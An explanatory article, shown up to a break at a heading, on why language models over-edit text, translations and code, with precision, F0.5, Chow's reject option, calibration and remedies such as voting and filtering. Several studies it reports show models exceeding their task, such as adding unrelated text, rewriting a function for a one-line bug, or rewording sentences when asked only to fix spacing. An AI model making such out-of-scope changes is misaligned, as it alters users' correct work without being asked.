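# When an AI assistant should leave work unchanged: unnecessary edits to text, translations and code

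## What an unnecessary edit is, and how sure a system should be before it makes one

An unnecessary edit is a change to something that was already correct, or a change that goes beyond what the task required. AI assistants make such edits when asked to check an essay, revise a translation or repair a program. These edits are usually called overcorrection in grammar correction and translation, and over-editing in code. They range from harmless spelling swaps to rewrites of whole functions. In every case, the practical question is how sure a system should be before it changes someone else's work.

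A learner of English wrote a sentence containing the phrases "when the semester start" and "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling". Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, gave the sentence to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The model changed "start" to "starts", which the sentence needed. It also changed "can not" to "can't", added "the" before "beach" and replaced the British spelling "travelling" with the American one, then added irrelevant text about a new employee. A human annotator left those three phrases unchanged but corrected "get away from" to "get over", which the model did not do.

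### Four outcomes and how to count them

That sentence shows all four possible outcomes of a check. The model fixed one fault ("start"), missed another ("get away from"), changed correct wording in three places, and left the other correct words alone.

*Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) describes how ERRANT, a widely used scoring program, counts edits. ERRANT lists the edits that turn the original into the human correction, then those that turn the original into the system's version. An edit on both lists is a fault fixed, an edit only on the human's list is a fault missed, and an edit only on the system's list is an unnecessary edit.

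Precision is the share of a system's edits that were needed, and recall is the share of real faults that the system fixed. Leaving the stray text aside, Llama made four edits to the learner's sentence and one was needed, so its precision is 1/4. It fixed one of the two faults, so its recall is 1/2.

Both ratios depend on the annotator's opinions. In *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) had two trained experts correct text from websites, making only the smallest changes that grammar required. The experts often disagreed about which sentences contained an error. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.39 for one part of the collection and 0.44 for the other. Some edits that count as unnecessary when compared with one expert's version would therefore count as necessary when compared with the other's.

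### Two editors

A system that edits freely tends to have high recall and low precision, and a cautious one the reverse. To rank them, researchers combine the two ratios into a single score. With P for precision and R for recall, the formulas are:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

F1 treats the ratios alike, while F0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall. What that weight means is easier to see with the counts written out:

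F0.5 = 1.25 × fixed / (1.25 × fixed + 0.25 × missed + unnecessary)

Below the line, one unnecessary edit weighs as much as four missed faults.

Suppose a text has 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are wrong. Editor A fixes 90 of the wrong sentences and alters 90 correct ones. Editor B fixes 50 and alters 9 correct ones. The last two rows of the table show the same editors on a cleaner text, where only 10 sentences in 1,000 are wrong.

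| | Faults fixed | Faults missed | Correct sentences altered | Correct sentences left alone | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A, 100 wrong | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.643 | 0.549 |
| Editor B, 100 wrong | 50 | 50 | 9 | 891 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.629 | 0.744 |
| Editor A, 10 wrong | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.153 | 0.102 |
| Editor B, 10 wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 | 980 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.357 |

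On the first text, A scores slightly higher on F1 and B scores much higher on F0.5, so the choice of score decides the winner. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2013) ranked competing correction systems by F1. The organisers switched to F0.5 a year later to put precision first, and most of the field still uses it. *CSRP* (2026), a study of Chinese text correction, uses F0.5 as its main measure because it penalises overcorrection. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* repeats the usual justification, which is that a corrector should make a change only when it is quite sure, because missing a correction matters less than making a wrong one.

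In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) first asked seven language models to fix all errors. The models behaved like editor A, with high recall and a precision often below 45%. The researchers then told the models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points, but F0.5 rose by 1.1 to 10.9 points for six of the seven models and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6. So a sentence or two of instruction can move a model a good part of the way from editor A towards editor B, but the model then misses some faults it would otherwise have fixed.

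### Why cleaner input makes the same editor worse

Neither editor's behavior changes in the lower half of the table. A still fixes 90% of the wrong sentences and alters 10% of the correct ones. But there are now 990 correct sentences and only 10 wrong ones, so A makes 99 unnecessary edits and 9 needed ones. Its precision drops from 0.50 to 0.08, while its recall stays at 0.90. This is the base-rate effect, and it also affects B, whose precision falls to a third.

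Flachs and colleagues tested the effect directly on two leading correction systems of the time. They varied the share of wrong sentences in existing collections of text by removing correct sentences or adding more from the same source. Precision rose sharply with the share of wrong sentences. Recall did not change, because a correct sentence contains no errors to miss. Precision still differed between kinds of text with the same share of wrong sentences, so subject matter and style also affect it.

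Newer models show the same pattern. Goto and colleagues tested gemma-2-9b-it, a Google model, on three English collections, which were JFLEG (learner sentences with many corrections), BEA-2019 (learner and student essays) and ordinary website text. Recall barely changed across the three, at 65.0%, 64.4% and 63.9%, but precision fell from 72.5% to 58.4% to 29.4%. The share of sentences with errors may not explain the whole drop, because JFLEG's annotators also accepted changes for fluency, so an edit that goes beyond fixing errors is more likely to count as needed there.

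Developers tend to test correctors on learner essays, which contain many errors, but people then use them on text that a competent writer has already proofread. A good score on the essays is therefore poor evidence of how well a corrector will handle proofread text.

F-scores don't work on text without errors, because recall is undefined when there are no errors to find. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of Chinese professional writing, instead counts edits per 100 characters on error-free passages, where the right number is zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters with one retrieval-based method and 0.391 with an agent-based method, which is still an unnecessary edit about every 250 characters.

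### Measuring the size of an edit

Counts also don't measure how big a change is. Researchers measure this with edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text or program into another. Changing "start" to "starts" inserts one letter, and changing "travelling" to "traveling" deletes one. The distance is 1 in both cases, though only the first edit was needed. Edit distance therefore helps identify unnecessary editing only when there is a baseline to compare it with. The natural baseline is the minimal edit, the smallest change that fixes the fault.

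Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in working functions so that they knew the minimal edit in advance. They measured the distance in code tokens (names, operators, punctuation marks) instead of letters, so that a long variable name counted no more than a short one, and divided by the token count of the longer version. They then subtracted the minimal repair's distance to get the excess. If one token in a 100-token function is wrong, the minimal repair has a distance of 0.01. A model that replaces 21 tokens has a distance of 0.21 and an excess of 0.20.

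This catches oversized fixes that the four outcomes miss. In one of their cases, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines to fix a one-line bug, and the result passed every test, so the four outcomes would count it only as a fixed fault.

### When an edit is worth making

All these scores measure an editor's work afterwards, against known answers. When deciding whether to make an edit, a system has only the proposed edit and some probability p that it is needed. The right decision depends on p and three other quantities: the benefit b of a needed edit, the harm h of an unnecessary one, and the effort c that someone spends reviewing an edit, whether or not it was needed.

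Making the edit brings b with probability p and costs h with probability 1 − p, and it costs c in any case. Its expected value is

pb − (1 − p)h − c

Keeping silent has a value of zero. The cost of leaving a fault in place does not need its own term, because b already measures how much better off the person is with the fault fixed than with the fault left in. The edit is worth making if its expected value is above zero, which rearranges to

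p > (h + c) / (b + h)

With b = 1, h = 3 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 3.2/4, or 0.8. At this threshold, a system should leave a sentence alone even when it is 75% sure the sentence is wrong.

The 0.8 threshold depends on the harm, benefit and review time assumed, which vary a great deal. If harm equals benefit and review takes no time, the threshold is 0.5. If the fault is serious, such as a bug whose fix has a benefit of 10 units, and h and c are as before, the threshold falls to about 0.25. With the original benefit and c, even an edit that could do no harm would need a 20% chance of being needed to justify the reader's time. If the burden of review equals the benefit of the fix, the threshold reaches 1 and the system should never edit.

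We can use the same numbers to value an editor's whole output. After review, a needed edit gains 0.8 units and an unnecessary edit loses 3.2, so an editor breaks even when it makes four needed edits for each unnecessary one, a precision of 0.8. On the text with 100 wrong sentences, A loses 216 units and B gains about 11. On the cleaner text, A loses about 310 and B loses 28. The do-nothing baseline, which returns the input unchanged, always scores zero, which is better than three of the four results in the table, though F0.5 would give it no credit.

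If the editors keep their habits, A's edits do more good than harm only when more than about 31% of sentences are wrong, and B's only when more than about 7% are. Above about 47%, A is the better editor, because the errors B misses do more harm than A's unnecessary edits. Flachs and colleagues found errors in 86.4% of JFLEG's sentences and in 25.6% of those from general websites, so an editor like A would improve the JFLEG text but make the website text worse overall.

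A can still be useful, since an editor with a precision of 0.5 may produce many edits worth making. It lacks a gate, a component that compares each edit's confidence score with the threshold and lets the edit through or blocks it. B could even be the same program as A with a gate attached. *A Simple but Effective Classification Model for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) describes an early gate that let a program replace a word only if the program's preferred form differed from the writer's and had a probability above a set level, for example 0.9, with a separate level for each type of error. Developers can also train a model with rewards that favour making no edit in doubtful cases, so that the model learns something like a threshold.

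### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. A machine that must name every character will misread smudged ones, so Chow let it reject a character, which meant making no decision and sending the character for "rescan or manual inspection".

Chow's rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − t. The number t depends on three costs: Wc for a correct answer, Wr for a rejection and We for an error.

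t = (Wr − Wc) / (We − Wc)

In editing, the "answer" is making the proposed edit and the "rejection" is keeping silent. Silence has no loss, so Wr = 0. A needed edit has a loss of c − b, which is negative because it is a gain, and an unnecessary edit has a loss of h + c. Then t = (b − c)/(b + h), and 1 − t equals the threshold (h + c)/(b + h). With the values above, t is 0.2.

Two of Chow's results apply here. First, at most a share t of the accepted answers can be wrong, so a system that edits only when the probability that an edit is needed exceeds 0.8 will have a precision of at least 0.8, as long as its probabilities are right. Second, each further rejection at the threshold removes t errors, so holding back five more borderline edits prevents one unnecessary edit and gives up four needed ones. With a loss of 3.2 for an unnecessary edit and 0.8 for a missed one, the loss prevented equals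 the loss incurred. Raising the threshold further gives up more and more needed edits for each unnecessary one prevented, and Chow remarked that removing the last errors generally takes excessive rejection.

Chow's rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but an unnecessary change to a dosage in a leaflet is worse than an unnecessary change to a spelling in a holiday email. A system that can tell such cases apart should use a higher threshold where h is higher.

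Researchers still use the rule as a starting point, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it as its first theorem. Rejecting is now called abstention, which in editing means deciding to make no change. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for abstention, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity means the input does not settle the answer, as with a sentence that is wrong on one reading and fine on another. Novelty means the input is unlike anything in the training data, as when an editor meets an unfamiliar dialect or a company's private coding conventions. An editor's confidence deserves little trust in such cases. An editor can also over-abstain, which means making no change where one was needed. Editor B does this often, since it leaves half the faults in place.

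### When the confidence score is wrong

So far we have assumed that p is a true probability. A real system has only a score, which may be inaccurate. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the edits it scores at 0.8 should turn out to be needed.

Suppose a system gives each edit in a batch a score of 0.9, but only 60% of them are needed. A threshold of 0.8 lets them all through, at an average loss of 0.8 units per edit. If an underconfident system gives a score of 0.6 to edits that are needed 95% of the time, the same threshold blocks them and forgoes an average of 0.6 units per edit. In both cases the threshold was calculated correctly, but it is in the wrong place for the scores the system gives. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows formally that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade between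 errors and rejections once the probability estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which improved on the single threshold in a test on satellite and aerial image data.

Calibration can also fail when a system is used on text with a different base rate of errors. If a suspicious phrase justifies a confidence of 0.8 in a text where one sentence in ten is wrong, evidence of the same strength justifies only about 0.27 where one in a hundred is wrong. A confidence threshold tuned on learner essays will therefore allow far too many edits to a professional's draft.

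A badly calibrated score can still be useful if edits with higher scores are more often needed, because the system only has to know which side of the threshold an edit falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. So a developer can take a sample of edits already labelled as needed or unneeded, sort them by score, and look for the point below which fewer than 80% are needed. The score at that point becomes the cut-off.

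Goto and colleagues did much the same with a crude score. They had a model correct each sentence eight times, with some randomness, and counted how many of the eight versions contained a given edit. Precision tended to rise with the number of votes, so the votes were useful for ranking edits, even though six votes out of eight doesn't mean a 75% chance that the edit is needed. They chose the cut-off for each collection using separate sentences with known corrections. For the three models without special training in grammar correction, the cleaner text needed a higher cut-off, as the base-rate arithmetic predicts. The best cut-off was all eight votes on website text and between one and three on JFLEG.

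### Pointing at a fault without touching it

Instead of changing a passage or keeping silent, a system can flag a possible fault, which means pointing it out and leaving the text as it is. Chow's machine similarly passed a doubtful character to a human inspector, and Hendrickx and colleagues describe models that defer uncertain cases to an expert.

Handling a flag may take the person more effort than reviewing a finished edit, because they have to decide whether anything is wrong and work out the correction themselves. Suppose it takes 0.5 units of effort, against 0.2 for reviewing an edit, and assume for now that the person always judges correctly. The expected value of a flag is then pb − 0.5, with no term for harm because correct work stays unchanged. To maximize expected value with b = 1 and h = 3 as before, the system should leave the work alone when p is below 0.5, flag when p is between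 0.5 and 0.9, and edit when p is above 0.9.

The option to flag thus raises the confidence threshold for editing from 0.8 to 0.9, because flagging a suspected error is safer than making a doubtful edit. How much the threshold rises depends on how the user responds to flags. A user who trusts the assistant too much may rewrite a correct sentence just because it was flagged, which brings back part of the harm. Too many false alarms may also lead users to stop reading the flags, and most of the benefit is then lost.

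## Correcting grammar: language models that rewrite correct sentences

Grammatical error correction is the task of removing mistakes from a text. Researchers judge the results by one of two standards. Under minimal correction, a system fixes errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation and otherwise keeps the writer's wording. Under fluency correction, it may also reword and reorder a sentence until it reads as if a native speaker had written it.

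The same edit can be right under one standard and wrong under the other. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a learner who wrote that "The public transportation will rich", so that people could build "more station for suburban and more public car to carry this". A human annotator removed "The", inserted "be" and made "station" and "car" plural. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could. It made all of these corrections except removing "The", but it also replaced "rich" with "improved" and "carry" with "accommodate", and added "area" after "suburban".

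The extra changes are improvements by the fluency standard, since the annotator's version still contains "for suburban" and "to carry this". They are unnecessary edits by the minimal standard. GPT-3.5 made six edits, counted word by word, and three match the annotator's, so its precision is 0.5. Its precision would be 1 if the annotator had allowed the rewording.

The best-known shared tasks for learner English, where research teams compete on the same texts, use the minimal standard and score systems with F0.5, which favors precision over recall. Karpo and Chernodub also argue that small corrections help learners revise their own errors while keeping what they meant to say. Park and colleagues, by contrast, consider high recall essential because they think feedback should make students aware of their mistakes. Neither paper tests these claims on students.

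### What chat models did in 2023 and 2024

Early chat models scored well when judged against fluency corrections but badly when judged against minimal edits. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, list the scores on JFLEG, whose annotators corrected for fluency. JFLEG is scored with GLEU, which rewards a correction for sharing short word sequences with the human ones. GPT-4 scored 65.0 in 2023, while the human corrections averaged 62.4 on the same measure. On BEA-2019, where annotators made minimal edits, GPT-4's F0.5 was only 52.8. T5 XXL, an older kind of model trained for the task, had already reached 75.9. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 in one early test on BEA-2019, with a recall of 69.7% but a precision of 34.6%, so about two in three of its edits did not match the annotators' corrections.

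*Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction* (Davis, Caines and colleagues, 2024) tested seven open and three commercial models on four collections of learner English. It found that the wording of the prompt alone can move open models between minimal and fluent correction, as earlier work had found for GPT-3. A 2024 study by Zeng and colleagues, cited by Karpo and Chernodub, found that overcorrection occurred mostly in advanced learners' writing. The base-rate effect would predict this, because advanced learners make fewer errors.

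Chat models overcorrect partly because they write the whole sentence out again, including the parts that were right, and favour probable words at each step. They therefore tend to replace correct but less common wording with common wording. In *A Chunk-based Chain of Thought Prompting Method for Mitigating Over-Correction*, Chang and Zhu show this with a Chinese sentence about a father called Li Hua who works in Xiamen and is often away from home. The last clause lacked a subject, and replacing a stray "so" with "he" would have fixed it. A model given a plain request for correction also moved the father's name to the front of the sentence. Some older correctors avoided this problem by producing a list of edits instead of a new sentence, which left all other words unchanged.

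### How far prompting gets in 2026

Current models still overcorrect when the prompt only asks them to fix errors, but a careful prompt now prevents most of the unnecessary edits. Besides telling the model to make minimal edits, Karpo and Chernodub tried giving it eight corrected examples, listing 25 permitted types of error, sending sentences in batches, and having Claude Opus 4.6 revise the prompt one change at a time, with each change kept only if it raised F0.5.

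With all of these, Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision on the BEA-2019 test, the share of its edits that matched the annotators' corrections, rose from 53.3% to 82.3%. Its recall fell from about 74% to about 66%, and its F0.5 rose from 56.5 to 78.3.

Adding examples restored some of the recall lost to the minimal-edit instruction for six of the seven models. Adding the list of error types helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, and made the other commercial models worse. The final prompt for the Gemini models replaced the list with a plain description of what to fix and what to leave alone, and included five examples, one of which needed no edit.

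Karpo and Chernodub batched sentences to save time and money, but batching unexpectedly also changed how many the models left untouched. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 33.8% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the share rose from 43.8% to 80.7%. Only about a third of the sentences in this collection are correct, so in the largest batches Qwen3-8B left most of the wrong sentences alone too. F0.5 peaked at 15 sentences per batch for the three strongest models and at five for Qwen3-8B. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model with a long input gives less attention to each sentence and catches only the obvious errors, but they have not tested this.

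A prompt tuned for one model may not work on another. The prompt tuned for the Gemini models cut Qwen3-8B's recall to 6.8%, which is close to correcting nothing. Tuning also didn't always help on other texts. It slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the older CoNLL-2014 test, perhaps because the prompts were fitted to the habits of the BEA-2019 annotators. The researchers ran each setup once, and only on learner essays.

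### Training on sentences that need no correction

Developers who can retrain a model can also train it on more sentences that are already correct. Researchers used to remove such sentences from the training data to raise recall, because neural correctors trained from scratch missed too many errors.

Staruch and colleagues tested how training on correct sentences affects Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained it on three versions of the same data. The first contained only sentences with errors, and the second also included the correct sentences, which made up about a third of the total. The third added to the second a new pair for each correction. For example, if the data corrected "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat", the new pair had "Alice has a cat" as both the input and the answer. This raised the share of correct inputs to about 60%.

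| Training data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Unnecessary edits per 100 real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 38 |
| Correct sentences kept | 69.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 26 |
| Extra correct sentences added | 71.4 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 21 |

The last column follows from the precision and recall. For every 100 faults, keeping the correct sentences prevented about 12 unnecessary edits and lost fewer than two needed ones. Adding more correct sentences prevented about four more unnecessary edits and lost about as many needed ones. Both steps are worthwhile if an unnecessary edit does as much harm as four needed edits do good, as in the example with a threshold of 0.8, but the first step prevented far more unnecessary edits for each needed edit lost.

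The researchers then changed the order of training. In the final stage, they trained the model first on only sentences with errors and then on only correct ones, from which it could learn only to copy its input. The learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, determined how cautiously the model edited. At the lowest rate tested, precision was 65.9% and recall 58.2%. At a rate five times higher, precision was 79.7% and recall 24.8%.

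The learning rate thus works much like a threshold, but it is hard to set. Recall halved between a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and one of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and each new model or dataset needs its own tuning. A larger version, Gemma 2 27B, trained with this method for only two or three hours on four data-centre processors, reached an F0.5 of 78.7 on the BEA-2019 test, the best score for a single model. Gemini 3.1-Pro, with no training for the task, came within 0.4 points of that score.

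### Provoking overcorrection and then filtering it

In PoCO (Post-Correction via Overcorrection), Park and colleagues deliberately let the large model overcorrect. They took a prompt that other researchers had written for GPT-3.5, removed the request to leave the sentence structure unchanged as far as possible, and told the model to "find as many errors as you can". A much smaller model, T5 Large, then receives both the learner's sentence and the overcorrected one, and writes the final version.

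The researchers trained the small model on two kinds of target. One was the annotator's correction. The other, which they call the recovered target, keeps the large model's edits where they agree with the annotator's and restores the learner's words everywhere else. For the sentence about public transportation, the recovered target keeps "be", "stations" and "cars" but goes back to "rich", "suburban" and "carry". It also keeps "The", which the annotator removed, because the large model had not changed it. The small model learns to catch errors that the large one missed from the annotator's corrections, and to undo unnecessary edits from the recovered targets.

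On the BEA-2019 test, GPT-3.5's deliberately overcorrected text had a precision of 51.9% and a recall of 69.4%. Filtering raised precision to 78.0% and lowered recall to 67.8%. For every 100 real errors, unnecessary edits fell from about 64 to 19, with a net loss of fewer than two needed corrections. Recall fell more on CoNLL-2014, from 57.9% to 51.9%.

Both kinds of target mattered. The small model reached a precision of 73.9% with the annotators' corrections alone and 78.2% with recovered targets alone, but recall fell to 63.4% with recovered targets alone.

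The researchers also asked large models to do the filtering. They gave each model the original sentence, the overcorrected version and a cautious version from a small T5 model, with the changes marked and the problems with each version explained. GPT-4 Turbo lowered precision from 51.9% to 45.7%, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 also lowered it. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones follow instructions about minimal editing better, so the result may no longer hold. It does show that telling a model about overcorrection is different from training it on examples of edits to undo.

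### Voting on each edit

Goto and colleagues' method uses only the eight outputs and the vote count described earlier, with no second model or training. An edit goes into the final text if enough of the outputs contain it.

Suppose a learner writes "My sister live in Leeds and work at hospital", and the annotator's version has "lives", "works" and "a hospital". Eight invented outputs contain these edits:

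| Edit | Votes out of 8 | In the annotator's version? |
|---|---|---|
| "live" to "lives" | 8 | yes |
| "work" to "works" | 7 | yes |
| add "a" before "hospital" | 5 | yes |
| add a comma after "Leeds" | 4 | no |
| add "currently" before the first verb | 2 | no |
| add "a local" before "hospital" | 1 | no |
| add "the" before "hospital" | 1 | no |

Suppose the last four edits come from eight different outputs. Then none of the outputs matches the annotator's version, and choosing the best one would still leave an unwanted change. Voting can combine their good parts. With a threshold of two votes, three of the five surviving edits are needed, so precision is 0.6 and recall is 1. At four votes, "currently" is dropped and precision rises to 0.75. At five, the comma is dropped too, and the result matches the annotator's version. A threshold of seven removes the needed "a" and cuts recall to two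 thirds, and a threshold of eight leaves only "lives".

The correction for the missing article received fewer votes partly because the article could be supplied in more than one way. When an error has several good corrections, votes can split among them, so that none reaches a high threshold even when nearly every output includes a correction.

In the learner's sentence about the semester, a threshold of two removed the irrelevant text about a new employee, and a threshold of seven left only the change from "start" to "starts". No threshold shown produced the annotator's other correction, "get over", because voting can only choose among edits the model proposed.

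The gains were largest on text with few errors. On ordinary website text, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F0.5 rose from 22.9 to 36.9, as precision rose from 19.8% to 37.9% and recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%. The threshold was eight, so an edit was kept only if it appeared in every output, yet more than six in ten of the kept edits were not in the experts' corrections. A model that always favors a certain wording will make the same edit every time, so agreement among its outputs is then a poor sign that the edit is needed.

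Voting helped less, or lowered scores, where sentences needed many changes. For German learner text, where annotators changed 2.8 words per sentence on average, voting lowered the F0.5 of gemma-3-12b-it from 56.5 to 52.8. For Ukrainian, where they changed about one word per sentence, it raised the score from 40.3 to 42.5. The Czech score also improved, even though annotators had changed 2.3 words per sentence.

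Across ten prompts for gemma-2-9b-it, voting also raised the average F0.5 on website text from 27.7 to 36.2, and scores varied slightly less between prompts. Voting requires eight outputs instead of one, and using more than eight brought little further gain.

The table compares the remedies on the BEA-2019 test. The systems start from different models, so the gain within each pair of rows is more informative than the ranking.

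| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to find every error | 51.9 | 69.4 | 54.6 |
| The same, filtered with PoCO | 78.0 | 67.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, one output | 54.8 | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, seven votes out of eight | 73.8 | 53.7 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, plain prompt | 53.3 | about 74 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, tuned prompt and batches | 82.3 | about 66 | 78.3 |
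| Gemma 2 27B, trained for minimal edits | 82.3 | 67.0 | 78.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, Karpo and Chernodub matched the voting result with a single output per sentence, scoring 68.8 with a tuned prompt and batches of five.

### When a valid correction counts as an error

All these scores treat the annotators' corrections as the only right answers, and most collections have only one or two per sentence. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "They can build a day habit to eat less salt to avoid hypertension", in which the annotator changed "day" to "daily". A system that writes "everyday" instead has fixed the error acceptably, but the scoring program ERRANT penalises it twice, for an unnecessary edit and for a missed error. Adding more corrections by hand cannot solve this, because even short sentences have over 1,000 valid corrections on average, according to a 2018 estimate.

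Annotators also overlook errors. Staruch and colleagues found this by accident when they used Llama 3 70B to restore normal spacing in the corrected sentences of the BEA-2019 development set. The model went beyond the task and changed the wording of 6.5% of the sentences. The researchers checked every one of these changes and judged 81% of them essential, such as "parties" where the annotator had left "party". At least 5% of the corrected sentences therefore still contained an error, and a system that fixes such an error loses points.

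*CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of the problem by dividing the edits that don't match the reference into two groups. Necessary false positives change a passage that needed changing, but not to the annotator's wording. Only unnecessary false positives, which change a passage the annotator left alone, are overcorrection.

One of their examples starts from "Nowadays the technologies were improved lot compared for the last century". The annotator deleted "the", changed "were" to "have" and changed "for" to "to". The system also deleted "the", but it left "were" alone, changed "for" to "in" and turned "century" into "centuries". It thus fixed one fault, missed one, repaired one wrongly and made one unnecessary edit. CLEME2.0 gives a separate score for each:

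hit = fixed / (fixed + wrongly repaired + missed)

wrong = wrongly repaired / (fixed + wrongly repaired + missed)

under = missed / (fixed + wrongly repaired + missed)

over = unnecessary / (fixed + wrongly repaired + unnecessary)

Here each score is 1/3, and so is precision. Only one of the system's three edits, the "centuries" edit, was unnecessary, but precision alone would suggest that two were.

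To combine the four scores into one, the researchers chose the weights that best reproduced people's rankings of correction systems. For scores over a whole collection, the weights were 0.45 for hits, 0.35 for wrong repairs and only 0.05 for overcorrection. When they averaged over single sentences, the weight for overcorrection was 0.20. People who compare corrected sentences seem to care much less about extra edits than F0.5 implies. However, some of those rankings cover systems from 2014, long before chat models began rewriting whole sentences.

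An optional version of CLEME2.0 also weights each edit by its estimated effect on meaning, but the estimates are not always accurate. In a sentence about genetic disease, a system changed "this result" to "the results", which makes little difference, and "our relatives" to "their relatives", which changes whose relatives they are. CLEME2.0 gave the two edits almost the same weight, 0.019 and 0.021.

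CLEME2.0 would still count "everyday" as a wrong repair. JELV (Judge of Edit-Level Validity) checks whether the edit is acceptable in its own right. For each edit that ERRANT would call a false positive, it builds two sentences that differ only in that edit and otherwise match the reference. The edit is valid if the result is grammatical, keeps the meaning or makes it clearer, and reads more smoothly. A valid edit counts as a corrected error. In the sentence about salt, JELV accepts "everyday" but rejects "and thus", which the system had added before "to avoid".

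Zhan and colleagues tested the judge on 2,797 such pairs. They had accepted 835 as valid without checking because these pairs came from JFLEG's human corrections. Experts judged the other 1,962 and found 624 (32%) valid. That share is only a rough guide to how much measured overcorrection is spurious, because 844 of the 1,962 pairs came from a collection of revisions to argumentative essays.

If a third of the false positives in each test were actually valid, Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision would rise from 53% to about 68% with a plain prompt and from 82% to about 88% with the tuned prompt. Llama's precision on website text, without voting, would rise from 20% to about 45%.

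Even this estimate probably understates the problem by the standard of minimal correction, because JELV accepts edits that make an already grammatical sentence smoother. That standard forbids such edits, so counting them as valid changes the standard. By contrast, "everyday" for "daily" is a true measurement error, because the learner's phrase was wrong and both corrections fix it. Zhan and colleagues recognise the difference and give overcorrections their own penalty, which they adjust to match human judgments.

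The automatic judge also makes mistakes. A chain of three large models agreed with the experts on 91% of test cases. The smaller classifier that the researchers use for scoring agreed on 79%.

Human judges often prefer the fluent version. When Zhan and colleagues compared scoring methods with human rankings of twelve correction systems, ERRANT's correlation with the rankings was 0.63. When they added two sets of fluent human corrections, it fell to −0.53, because people rated the fluent versions highly and ERRANT gave them low scores. The correlation for the JELV-based score stayed at 0.97. But these judges were comparing finished sentences, and a writer who has asked only for a grammar check may want something different.

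### Technical terms in Chinese theses

Edits that make a specialist sentence smoother can also make it wrong. In *ScholarGEC*, Kong, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and ERNIE Bot 4.0 a geology sentence containing a miswritten phrase for "a series of" and the technical term "mineral constituents". All three models fixed or removed the phrase, but they also altered the term or the words around it. One wrote "minerals", another "mineral combinations" and the third "sediments composed of minerals". Qwen 2.5 also changed the description of a lake from "sensitive to climate change" to "under the influence of climate change".

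The new sentences would pass a check for grammar and fluency, but their meaning is wrong, and someone outside the discipline may not notice. Using a different reference would not justify these edits either, because the original term was correct.

Kong and colleagues collected 51,412 sentence pairs from the theses of about 1,000 master's and doctoral students, and built a corrector that works in three steps. It first adds relevant facts from the discipline to the input. It then marks the words that seem wrong, or outputs a special "no error" symbol and leaves the sentence unchanged. Finally, it writes replacements for the marked words only. With this method, the precision of Qwen2.5 14B on thesis sentences rose from 25.6% to 37.8%. Recall rose from 49.6% to 55.3%, whereas most remedies for overcorrection reduce it. The added knowledge may have helped the model to recognise both real errors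 and correct terms. Even so, more than six in ten of its edits did not match the experts' corrections.

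## Editing machine translations: when returning the input unchanged wins

In automatic post-editing, a second system receives a source sentence and its machine translation, and returns a revised translation. It usually has no access to the translation system's internals, so it learns that system's typical mistakes from examples, each made up of a source sentence, its machine translation and a human-corrected version. Companies use post-editing systems to adapt a general translation system to a client's terms and style, and to reduce the work left for human post-editors.

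Researchers usually score the result with translation edit rate (TER), where lower scores are better. TER is the fewest edits needed to turn the system's text into the human correction, divided by the number of words in the correction and usually given as a percentage. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or moves a run of words to another place. If a 20-word correction differs from the system's text by one substituted word, one extra word and one moved phrase, TER is 3/20, or 15%.

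The do-nothing baseline is the TER of the machine translation before any editing. The better the translator, the harder this baseline is to beat.

### The 2023 shared task

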